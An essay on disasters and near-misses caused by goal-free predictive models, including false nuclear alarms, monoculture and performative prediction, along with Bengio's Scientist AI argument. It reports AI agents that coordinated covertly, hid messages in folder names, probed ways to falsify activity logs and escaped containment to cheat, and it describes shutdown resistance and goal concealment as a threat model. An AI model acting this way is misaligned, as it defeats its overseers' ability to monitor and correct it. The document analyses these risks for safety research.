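# Disasters and near-misses caused by trusted predictive models without goals

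## Predictive models without goals and how their errors cause harm

A predictive model turns data into a detection, an estimate or a forecast, such as whether a missile is in flight, how many people have influenza this week, or what a house will sell for in six months. Governments, banks and companies act on these outputs every day, mostly to their advantage, but some of the worst losses and closest calls of the past half-century began with a wrong output. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet early-warning system reported five missile launches from the United States, probably because sunlight had reflected off high clouds (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The United States had launched no missiles, and the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

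That system had no preference for war over peace, no plan, and no means of launching anything. Warnings about dangerous machines usually concern systems that pursue their own goals. It is less obvious how the output of a system without goals can lead to serious harm, and how much of that harm people can undo afterwards.

### What makes a model goal-free

A predictive model without goals outputs a detection, estimate or forecast. Unlike an agent, it does not choose its output to bring about a result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the range of actions through which a system can change the world; a person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but have none. Goal-directedness means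 preferring one state of the world to another and acting to get it, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. The paper proposes making AI safer by removing one or more of these properties, so its case depends on distinguishing them.

The line between models with and without goals is less clear than the definition suggests. The paper counts a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, as goal-free if its training score is log likelihood, which depends only on how much probability the model gave to what actually occurred. If the builders artificially give one class double weight, the classifier does have a preference. Many warning systems favour one class in this way because their designers fear a missed attack or tumour more than a false alarm.

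*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would go on switching it exactly as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same reasoning applies to the Soviet satellites. The same light on the sensor would produce the same alarm whether the alarm was connected to a bell or a missile silo, but the engineers would have cared a great deal about the difference. A model can therefore be goal-free while the institution using it may still have goals.

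A predictor without goals isn't necessarily accurate either. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that could forecast what agents will do, and even the effects of its own published answers, without choosing answers for their effects. The paper calls such a predictor honest, but states that it can still be wrong because of poor data, bad starting assumptions or too little computing power. The paper's safety argument sets aside harm from honest mistakes, which is the kind of harm the satellites nearly caused.

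### From data to harm

An error in a model's output causes harm only when it leads to a harmful action. Data goes into the model, the model produces an output, the output goes to a reader or a rule, and the resulting action causes harm. People can interrupt this sequence at any step.

A warning system can be misled by data that record something real, such as the reflected sunlight of 1983, or by data that should never have reached it. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how a Soviet radar commander ran the combat computer in training mode in January 1978 to show the system to a visiting party official. He did not tell higher command, and a simulated Chinese attack went up to the General Staff as a real alarm. A second source of data can stop such errors if it fails for different reasons from the first. Forden and colleagues write that after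 1983 the Soviet Union apparently kept one satellite watching the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

The model then adds its own assumptions, for instance that a bright infrared signal is rocket exhaust. Several explanations often fit the same data equally well. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary ways of training neural networks do not reward a model for spreading probability over all of them, so it may settle on one and return a confident answer that the evidence does not support. They propose averaging over every plausible explanation instead. If two explanations fit equally well, one implying a 90 percent chance of harm and the other none, the average is 45 percent, whereas a model that has settled on the harmless explanation returns zero.

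Users usually receive less information than the model contains. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2025), Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 forecasting experts about the harms they had seen. One said that people tend to look at the single-figure forecast and discard the uncertainty bounds around it. Publishers can show the range more prominently or withhold the answer. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues includes a layer that withholds a prediction when the estimated risk of releasing it, compared with giving no answer, passes a set threshold.

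Next, a person or an automatic rule acts on the model's output, which the model cannot do itself. Only a person can ask whether the output makes sense. Online shops, for example, reorder stock automatically from demand forecasts, without anyone looking at each order. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* show errors reaching this stage. In 1979 and 1980, computer tests and worn-out chips at NORAD, the North American air defence command, produced false warnings of Soviet attack, and American bomber and missile forces took alert actions in response. Commanders could reverse those actions. Splitting a response into a reversible stage and an irreversible one is among the most useful ways to stop an error from causing harm, and the Soviet launch procedure was also split this way.

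The last step, from action to harm, depends on safeguards such as a bank's capital, a hospital's spare beds or an evacuation plan. Failing to act can also cause harm, as when people stay indoors because a forecast gave no warning of an earthquake.

### False alarms, misses and calibration

A predictive model can raise a false alarm, detecting something that is not there, or miss something that is. For a given model, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, and the right balance depends on how much harm each causes. Suppose a false alarm causes harm F, a miss causes harm M, and the model gives the event a probability p. If acting on a true warning averts the loss, then acting has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and ignoring the warning has an expected harm of pM. Acting is better once p exceeds F/(F + M). When a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is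 1 percent, and a user who follows this rule may still respond to as many as 99 false alarms for each real event. That is sensible for a smoke detector, but where the response to a false alarm is itself a catastrophe, as a nuclear launch would be, F is at least as large as M and the threshold rises to a half or more.

The problem is worse when the event is rare, because most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. For example, if a hypothetical detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand, and a real attack comes on one night in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. Petrov's reasoning was somewhat similar. According to Podvig, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and one with only a handful of missiles even less likely.

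A model that outputs probabilities is well calibrated when those probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Calibration is valuable, but it describes an average and can hide the pattern of the errors. Suppose a lender's model gives every loan a 2 percent chance of default. In nineteen years out of twenty, 1 percent of the loans default, and in the twentieth year 20 percent do. The forecast is almost exactly right over the whole period, but the twentieth year still ruins the lender. If every other lender uses the same model, they all make the same error and are ruined in the same year.

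To learn whether a prediction was right, people need ground truth, which is a later or independent measurement of the thing predicted. The longer it takes to arrive, the longer an error can go undetected. Doctors' reports of influenza come in within weeks, a house sells within months, and a borrower can take years to default on a thirty-year mortgage. Podvig writes that the Soviet General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory to confirm an attack. Occasionally a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, which makes that outcome a poor test of the forecast. Researchers call this performative prediction. An interviewee of Rostami-Tabar and colleagues worried that publishing forecasts of events such as protests risks "causing the thing you're predicting to happen".

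### Trust as reliance

In the sense that matters for harm, a prediction is trusted when people or rules act on it without an effective independent check. This can happen even when people doubt the prediction. A bank may privately doubt a credit rating and still hold the amount of capital required for that rating. Soviet operators widely regarded their early-warning system as unreliable, yet its first alarm in 1983 still went up the chain of command automatically. Belief plays a part through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, but a payment system can send out bills based on an estimate that nobody believes.

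How well a check works depends on what it examines. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but Podvig writes that a military commission reportedly traced the alarm to software that mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The satellite's visual image bore directly on whether there were missiles, and it did not confirm any. To prevent harm, whoever makes the check also needs the time and authority to stop what comes next.

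### Scale and recoverability

Scale is the amount of harm, measured in deaths, money or people affected. Recoverability is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo the harm. The two vary independently, so a very large financial loss may be mostly recoverable while a single death is not recoverable at all.

It is a mistake to add different kinds of harm into one figure, because some are easier to repair than others. Money is the easiest to restore, although repayment often moves the loss to someone else. A Google data scientist told Rostami-Tabar and colleagues that flawed forecasts contributed to the collapse of the retailer Target's Canadian business, with a loss of $2.1 billion and the closure of 133 stores. Shareholders can absorb such a loss, but the staff of those stores may not be able to. Natural systems recover at a rate that money can do little to change. A fish stock can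 regrow if enough fish remain, but no budget makes them breed much faster. Harm to the course of a person's life is even harder to value in money, because a government can refund a debt that it wrongly demanded but cannot return the years the person spent owing it.

Two things make this harm hard to measure. First, a forecast is to blame only for the part of a loss that would not have happened without it, and house prices and fish stocks fall for many reasons. Second, it is unclear how to count near-misses, events in which a wrong prediction could have led to serious harm but was stopped. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues treat harm and the imposition of risk as interchangeable to keep their analysis simple, but the two differ greatly in the case of the 1983 alarm. It killed nobody, while the war it might have started could have killed a hundred million people on its first day, by an estimate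 quoted in Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019). How heavily to count that risk depends on how likely the alarm was to lead to war, and Podvig thinks the danger "somewhat exaggerated".

### The cases

| Case | What the model predicted | Who acted on it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile alarm, 1983 | Missile launches from the United States | Petrov, who reported it as false | No damage; a near-miss of disputed closeness |
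| Credit models, 2008 | Losses on pools of home loans | Banks, investors and regulators | Heavy losses across the financial system and a deep recession |
| Google Flu Trends, 2008–2015 | Current influenza levels, from web searches | Health officials and the public, who also had official counts | Large overestimates, little known harm; Google stopped publishing |
| Zillow, 2018–2021 | Resale prices of homes | Zillow, which bought homes on its own forecasts | Losses of hundreds of millions of dollars; Zillow closed the business |
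| Canada's northern cod, to 1992 | Size of the fish stock | Ministers who set catch limits | The stock collapsed and Canada closed the fishery |
| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Benefit recipients' fortnightly income | A government scheme that raised debts automatically | Unlawful demands to hundreds of thousands of people; later refunds |

Only Google's and Zillow's models come close to machine learning in the usual sense, in which a program extracts its own patterns from many examples. The Soviet algorithm picked out bright infrared signals, and Robodebt's central step was to divide a year's income evenly across its fortnights. These simpler cases still count because an output leads to harm in the same way whatever produced it. If anything, their simplicity makes them more instructive. Robodebt's demands went out even though anyone could have read the division and found the fault in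 it, which nobody can do with the millions of parameters in a large neural network.

The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, take a similarly broad view. In *Defining an “AI Incident”*, they admit that no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence and say they adapt their criteria as they go. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) count prediction and classification among the capabilities that make a system AI. They also ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system, and they usually leave out wrong answers that nobody relied on. The database lists the 1983 alarm as Incident 27, "Nuclear False Alarm".

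Under the guide's rules, it is debatable whether that entry counts as a near harm. A near harm requires that something independent of the system prevented the damage. A worker who cuts the power to a dangerous robot meets this requirement, but a robot that shuts itself down usually does not. If the system is only the satellites and their computers, Petrov was independent of it, like the worker. But the guide also allows an AI system to include its human operators, and validating alarms was Petrov's job. If the system includes the whole bunker, his judgment looks more like a safeguard that worked as designed.

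## The view that harm without goals stays limited

There are three main ways to interpret cases like these. The first is that a model without goals can do serious damage, but the damage stays limited because nothing in the model works to spread it or protect it from correction. The second is that the danger comes from how many people rely on the same model, and the third is that it comes from the people and institutions that chose to rely on it.

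The fullest defence of the view that harm without goals stays limited comes from research on future AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that a very intelligent system would be largely safe if it had no goals. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is building Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The system is unfinished, so the case for it still rests on argument rather than a record of use.

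### Why loss of control needs a goal

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They reason that a system with almost any goal will do better if it keeps running and gains influence over its surroundings. If people might switch it off, it has a reason to prevent them. While it is weaker than they are, it also has a reason to hide its goal and behave as they wish.

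The loss-of-control scenario requires all three properties that make up agency. Without affordances, a system cannot carry out a plan. Without broad intelligence, it cannot devise a good one, which is why a system that can only drive a car is less worrying. Without goals, it has no reason to plan. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI* that a highly intelligent system with vast affordances but no goals would have no reason to use them in any particular direction. Bengio and colleagues conclude that removing any one of the three properties should be enough to prevent most categories of loss-of-control risk.

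This claim covers most, but not all, categories of loss of control, and it does not cover other kinds of catastrophe. The same paper warns that wrong but highly confident predictions could lead to catastrophe when the stakes are high, and a system can make such predictions without having goals.

Under the Scientist AI proposal, the model would have no goals and could do nothing except compute probabilities. The proposal includes both restrictions because agency comes in degrees and goals can re-emerge. A model that only predicts human text has no goals, but someone can write a goal into its input and then act on the text it predicts. Similarly, a user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The model and the user together would then be an agent, even though the model itself would still have no goals.

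### Averaging over theories

Bengio and colleagues propose to remedy confident errors by having the model forecast with a weighted average of the predictions of all plausible theories. Each theory's weight is its likelihood multiplied by its prior. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gave to the observed data. The prior is higher for simpler theories and shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down.

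Suppose two theories are equally simple and explain the past equally well, but a proposed action has no chance of causing harm under the first and a 0.4 chance under the second. Averaging the two gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while a model that has settled on the first theory forecasts zero. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, precautions are justified once the chance of harm exceeds 1 percent, so the averaged forecast would call for them and the forecast of zero would not.

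The result depends heavily on the weights. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior, and the alarming theory takes three more bits to write down, it has an eighth of the other's weight and the average falls to about 0.04. If it takes ten more bits instead of three, the average is about 0.0004, well below the threshold. A theory's length in bits depends on the language used to write it, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose that language.

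In practice, nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. At the time of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the proposed methods only on specialised problems, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. If the network never finds the theory that predicts the harm, its average will be as overconfident as a single theory would be.

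If the approximation works, more computing power should bring the model closer to the correct average, since there is only one for a given prior and set of data. But an agent with a badly chosen goal can use the same computing power to find better ways around the people supervising it.

Averaging over theories makes a model's predictions reflect what the data leave uncertain, but it cannot supply the missing data. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories were equally good, Scientist AI would keep averaging them and would not seek an experiment to decide between them. This is part of what makes it safe, but it means people have to notice that the question is still open and gather the evidence.

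### Training that ignores consequences

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. One of the two main ways they see for unwanted goals to get in is imitation, since people write with purposes and a model that learns to continue their sentences may learn the purposes too. To prevent this, they propose to label the training data by source. The model would learn from statements like "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth", which is true even though Ptolemy's claim is false. It then has to infer whether the claim itself is true.

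Rewards are the other way a model could acquire goals. Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards the model for what happens after people use its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the need for this with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and also has to predict the team's results. The player can guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then throwing the game.

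Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical example of the problem. A marker stands on a line of whole numbers and moves up or down by one at each step. If the model publishes a 60 percent chance of a step up, that becomes the true chance, as does any other figure it publishes from 25 to 75 percent. Every forecast in this range is therefore calibrated, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model should give. The model could forecast 75 percent whenever the marker is below 5 and 25 percent whenever it is above, which would push the marker towards 5 while keeping every forecast calibrated. Training on the steps that followed would even encourage forecasts of 75 percent over forecasts of 50, because a step is easier to predict when one direction is more likely than the other.

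A consequence-invariant model cannot steer in this way. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely at the start and differ only by a relabelling, such as swapping up and down, the model has to treat them alike. Any pull towards 5 must come with an equal pull towards −5, so the model cannot drive the marker to 5 from every starting point. The paper notes a gap in this protection. Swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged, so a model could still steer the marker towards zero.

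A partly trained model will break the symmetry anyway because its errors are lopsided. The paper therefore requires only that the training process be consequence-invariant, meaning it must not favour a model over its mirror image. It needs a second argument to deal with the errors that remain.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The second argument begins with the designers, who name a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. The layer that withholds risky predictions, called the guardrail, then screens for that event. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the event by more than a set amount, compared with never releasing a prediction. (If an event has probability p, its log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

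Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. To bring about such a harm, a predictor would typically have to judge many dangerous steps safe, across many questions or users, in a pattern that fits together. They sort predictors into bands by their loss, a score for how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal average over theories. Their theorem then states that

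P ≤ C × R

P is the probability that the predictor is dangerous at any given step of training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, when the network's settings are random. C is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share in any band.

Suppose, for example, that no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and that training never multiplies that share by more than a thousand. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors in every band after training is at most C × R, so the share across all bands cannot be higher.

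The hard part is showing that R and C are small. For R, the authors argue that a predictor can be wrong in an enormous number of ways and that very few of them fit together into a harmful plan. Their example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 users might require it to let through 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 errors in all. If one predictor in a hundred makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

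The paper gives this figure only for a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But the figure does assume independence, and it is so small only for that reason. If a predictor that made one of the errors always made the rest, the share would be one in a hundred. The second reading of the record starts from errors that coincide in this way without any coordination.

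The argument for a small C depends on consequence-invariant training. Such training never rewards a predictor for causing the harm, so it can favour dangerous predictors only if something it does respond to happens to correlate with being dangerous. This argument is plausible but does not prove that C is small.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. They suggest training many networks from different random starts and searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not establish it. Researchers would also need to check that the ideal predictor is itself safe behind the guardrail. Many predictions that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

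### What the argument excludes

For the historical record, the theorem's exclusions matter more than its bound. The most important exclusion is for honest mistakes, by which Bengio and colleagues mean uncoordinated errors due to a lack of data or computing power. The theorem measures danger by the ideal average over theories, not by the truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even the ideal average may give it almost no probability, in which case the guardrail lets the prediction through and the predictor still counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards.

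They also leave out people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, and data that someone has selected to steer the results. The guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave for later work the question of whether it still holds when several interact.

Another limit comes from assuming that withholding a prediction is the safe choice. This makes sense in an example from LawZero, in which a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that answering would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction. The assumption makes less sense for a warning system, because people who receive no warning of a missile or an epidemic will usually carry on as if there were no threat. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where withholding a prediction is risky need a separate analysis.

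The formal argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the view as a whole. If its assumptions hold, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a model that causes harm through a long series of coordinated errors. The argument does not limit how much harm a single accidental error can cause. LawZero itself makes the fairly modest claim that the training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either.

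### Applying the view to past failures

Although this research is about future AI, much of its reasoning also applies to the simpler models behind past disasters. A model without goals can be badly wrong, but it does not hide its errors, resist correction or look for ways round a safeguard. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, claim a similar advantage for Scientist AI, because its training does not reward it for changing the world and so gives it no incentive to manipulate people, conceal information or acquire influence.

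AI agents with goals have already behaved very differently from predictive models without them. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. In 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test left notes for one another on a shared software service, though they were supposed to work separately. According to Lu and Bengio, the service stopped working and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, but the agents started again by writing messages in folder names. Some also tested a way to make the activity record show a different command from the one they had run.

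If a satellite reports sunlight as a missile and engineers add a second satellite with a different view, the first does not adapt its false signals to the new safeguard. The safeguard can still fail, but only if some other cause produces false signals in both satellites, and engineers can study such causes in advance. Evidence of the error also remains available, since a model that wrongly estimates influenza does not alter doctors' records to match. A published forecast can distort its own test by changing what people do, but a model without goals does not make the forecast for that purpose.

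If the view is right, the record should show harm spreading only as far as people extend their use of a model, because the model does nothing to extend its own reach. Independent measurements should reveal the error, and people should then be able to stop the harm by correcting the model or ignoring it. These limits depend on someone taking the measurements and being willing to act on them in time.

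The view is much weaker on damage that has already happened. Switching off a faulty model prevents further errors, but it does not recall a missile or restock a fishery. An error is easier to correct when the model has no goal, but the harm done before the correction depends on what people put at risk by relying on the prediction.

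## The view that trust and wide use are enough for catastrophe

On the second interpretation, a model without goals can cause a catastrophe as long as many people trust it and their activities depend on one another. One error then leads to many harmful actions before anyone can correct it.

Some writers on AI risk have made similar arguments, which don't depend on an AI system having goals. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because doing so leaves out how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 classification of AI risks includes harm from the combined effects of many systems, for which no single builder or user is responsible. The idea is older than modern AI, and its best-known version comes from the study of industrial accidents.

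### Accidents that careful people cannot prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he explained that a "normal accident" is one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more small failures combine unexpectedly and bring down the whole system. Such accidents require both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that no designer expected and no operator can understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part passes straight to the next because there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them (Perrow's book, quoted in *When Accidents Are Normal*). A university is complex but loosely coupled, because cancelling one lecture does not stop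 the one next door.

Perrow's remedy is to divide a system into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. He thinks people should abandon a system that can't be divided and could fail catastrophically, as he concluded about nuclear power in 1984.

A predictive model can make both conditions worse. If a company uses one demand forecast for purchasing, staffing and borrowing, an error in the forecast affects all three activities, which had looked separate. If software acts on the forecast immediately, nobody has time to notice the error first.

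Perrow used the term "normal accident" narrowly. He excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima because he blamed them on managers who had not tried hard to be safe. He also wrote that financial firms ignored years of warnings before the 2008 crisis, although tight coupling let the failures cascade. His theory is therefore better at explaining how a failure spreads than why it began.

### Nuclear warnings and the limits of backup

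The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons. His book *The Limits of Safety* describes false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when radar operators believed the United States was under attack. Operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, once reported that a nuclear attack would strike Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. Two events that would each have been routine alone had coincided. A simulation tape was playing just as a satellite appeared on the instruments, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*.

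The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also fit the theory, and the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes them. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers passed into the live warning display. The false attack appeared at the same time on screens at the bomber command's headquarters and the national military command centre. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

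In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip put the digit 2 in place of some zeros in routine messages, so they showed 2 and later 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Sagan argues that such alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Journalists at the time also raised the danger that Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning system and respond to it. A Pentagon official could not assure them that this would not happen.

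In both years, however, independent sensors showed there was no attack, and commanders stood their forces down. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts and to keep relying on the people in the system. Sagan thinks this was too optimistic, and the record is too short to show who is right. If each alarm had a one in ten chance of getting past every check, the checks would still stop five alarms in a row 59 percent of the time.

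Adding more checks does not always help. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warns of common-mode errors, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, and of social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the checking. Suppose one inspector misses 10 percent of faults. Two equally careful, independent inspectors would both miss only 1 percent, but if each relaxes and misses 40 percent, 16 percent get past them both, more than one careful inspector would miss. Something similar happened in August 2007, when crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber. Sagan writes in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The pilots flew them to Louisiana without knowing they were carrying nuclear weapons.

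### The arithmetic of a shared error

Common-mode errors become more likely when many institutions use the same model. This shared use is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all grow one crop and can lose it to a single disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who made the same comparison about lenders whose similar methods of judging credit failed together before the last recession.

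Suppose a disaster happens only if five banks misjudge the same risk in the same year, and each bank has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it. If their errors are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1 to the power of 5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same model, they are all wrong whenever it is wrong, so the chance is 1 in 10. Each bank is equally accurate in both cases, so none could discover the danger from its own record.

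Sharing only part of a model can be almost as bad as sharing all of it. Suppose each bank builds its own model, but all five buy data from one supplier, whose faults cause a tenth of each bank's errors. Those faults then mislead all five banks in about 1 year in 100, a thousand times as often as all five would be wrong together if their errors were independent. Making a fully shared model more accurate helps little, because its error rate would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.001 percent to make it as safe as five independent models with 10 percent error rates.

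This assumes that a disaster requires all five banks to fail. With independent models, at least one bank makes the error in 41 percent of years, compared with 10 percent for the shared model. If one bank's failure were enough for disaster, sharing a model would be safer. A shared model produces fewer bad years, but in each of them no healthy bank is left to support the others. The long quiet periods between bad years also make the shared model look more reliable than it is.

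In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey warned that wide use of deep learning could make financial firms' models and data more uniform and the financial system more fragile. Firms that receive the same wrong signal may all try to sell the same assets at once, when few others want to buy.

The bound that Bengio and colleagues proved does not limit this risk, because it excludes honest mistakes. If the arithmetic holds for past cases, even a very bad model should do limited damage when its errors are confined to one company, but a smaller error shared across a market could do far more.

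### When a more accurate model makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result is that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. They model two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

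Suppose there are three candidates, worth 12, 6 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks them correctly half the time, and the algorithm does so 53 percent of the time. Otherwise, each ranks them at random. The average results for each firm are as follows.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 7.63 | 7.57 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.77 | 7.59 |

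Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both switch. Each then ends up with 7.59 instead of the 7.63 it would have had if both had kept their recruiters. This happens because when the shared ranking is wrong, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, whereas an independent recruiter would have given it a fresh opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but leads both firms to switch and end up worse off.

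The loss in this example is less than half a percent, too small to count as a catastrophe. If the algorithm were correct 60 percent of the time instead of 53, both firms would be better off using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that everyday losses are large. It calculates the largest welfare loss that selfish choices can cause in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, though it does not settle the question for other models of monoculture. Individual applicants may still suffer if every employer rejects them for the same bad reason. But since the everyday losses look small, the case for catastrophe has to rest mainly on rare shared failures.

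### Forecasts that change the outcome

Trust can also cause harm by making a forecast come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default. The higher payments then make default more likely. This probably happens with many forecasts that people trust. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that it happens whenever a prediction concerns people, which is too strong, since a forecast has no effect if nobody acts on it.

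People usually retrain a model that no longer fits the data. Suppose that 70 percent of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast a 50 percent default rate, and that every ten points added to the forecast raises the true rate by one point. A forecast of 70 percent then produces a default rate of 72 percent. The bank retrains the model to forecast 72 percent, which produces 72.2 percent, and the forecast and the true rate soon settle at about 72.2 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data that its own use creates. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the data do not respond too strongly to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle.

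A stable forecast can look accurate while causing some of the harm it predicts. In this example, the bank would see that about 72 percent of the group defaulted, as forecast, but its records would not show that a lower interest rate could have prevented some of the defaults. The first interpretation relies on independent measurements to expose errors, but here the later measurement agrees with the forecast.

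It is also possible for several different forecasts to come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. Depositors read it and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published chance of a run is p, the true chance becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

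The table applies this formula to several forecasts. The penalty is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0.

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

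Announcing a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a bank run makes that the actual chance. The 10 and 90 percent forecasts have the same penalty, so scoring for accuracy does not favor the 10 percent forecast, which would probably save the bank. Announcing that a run is certain scores best because it makes the outcome easier to predict, even though it slightly overstates the chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never exactly matches the probabilities that result from announcing it. For questions with two possible answers, they can design scoring rules that make this gap as small as they like if the forecast's influence is limited, but this is impossible with three or more answers.

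A predictor that tried to improve its score by announcing that a bank run was certain would have a goal. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry that training might produce such a predictor by accident. A model's predictions cannot have influenced the historical data it is trained on, so training doesn't teach it whether to account for its influence or ignore it. If it did use its influence to make its predictions more accurate, it would favour predictable worlds. Those are not generally good worlds, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

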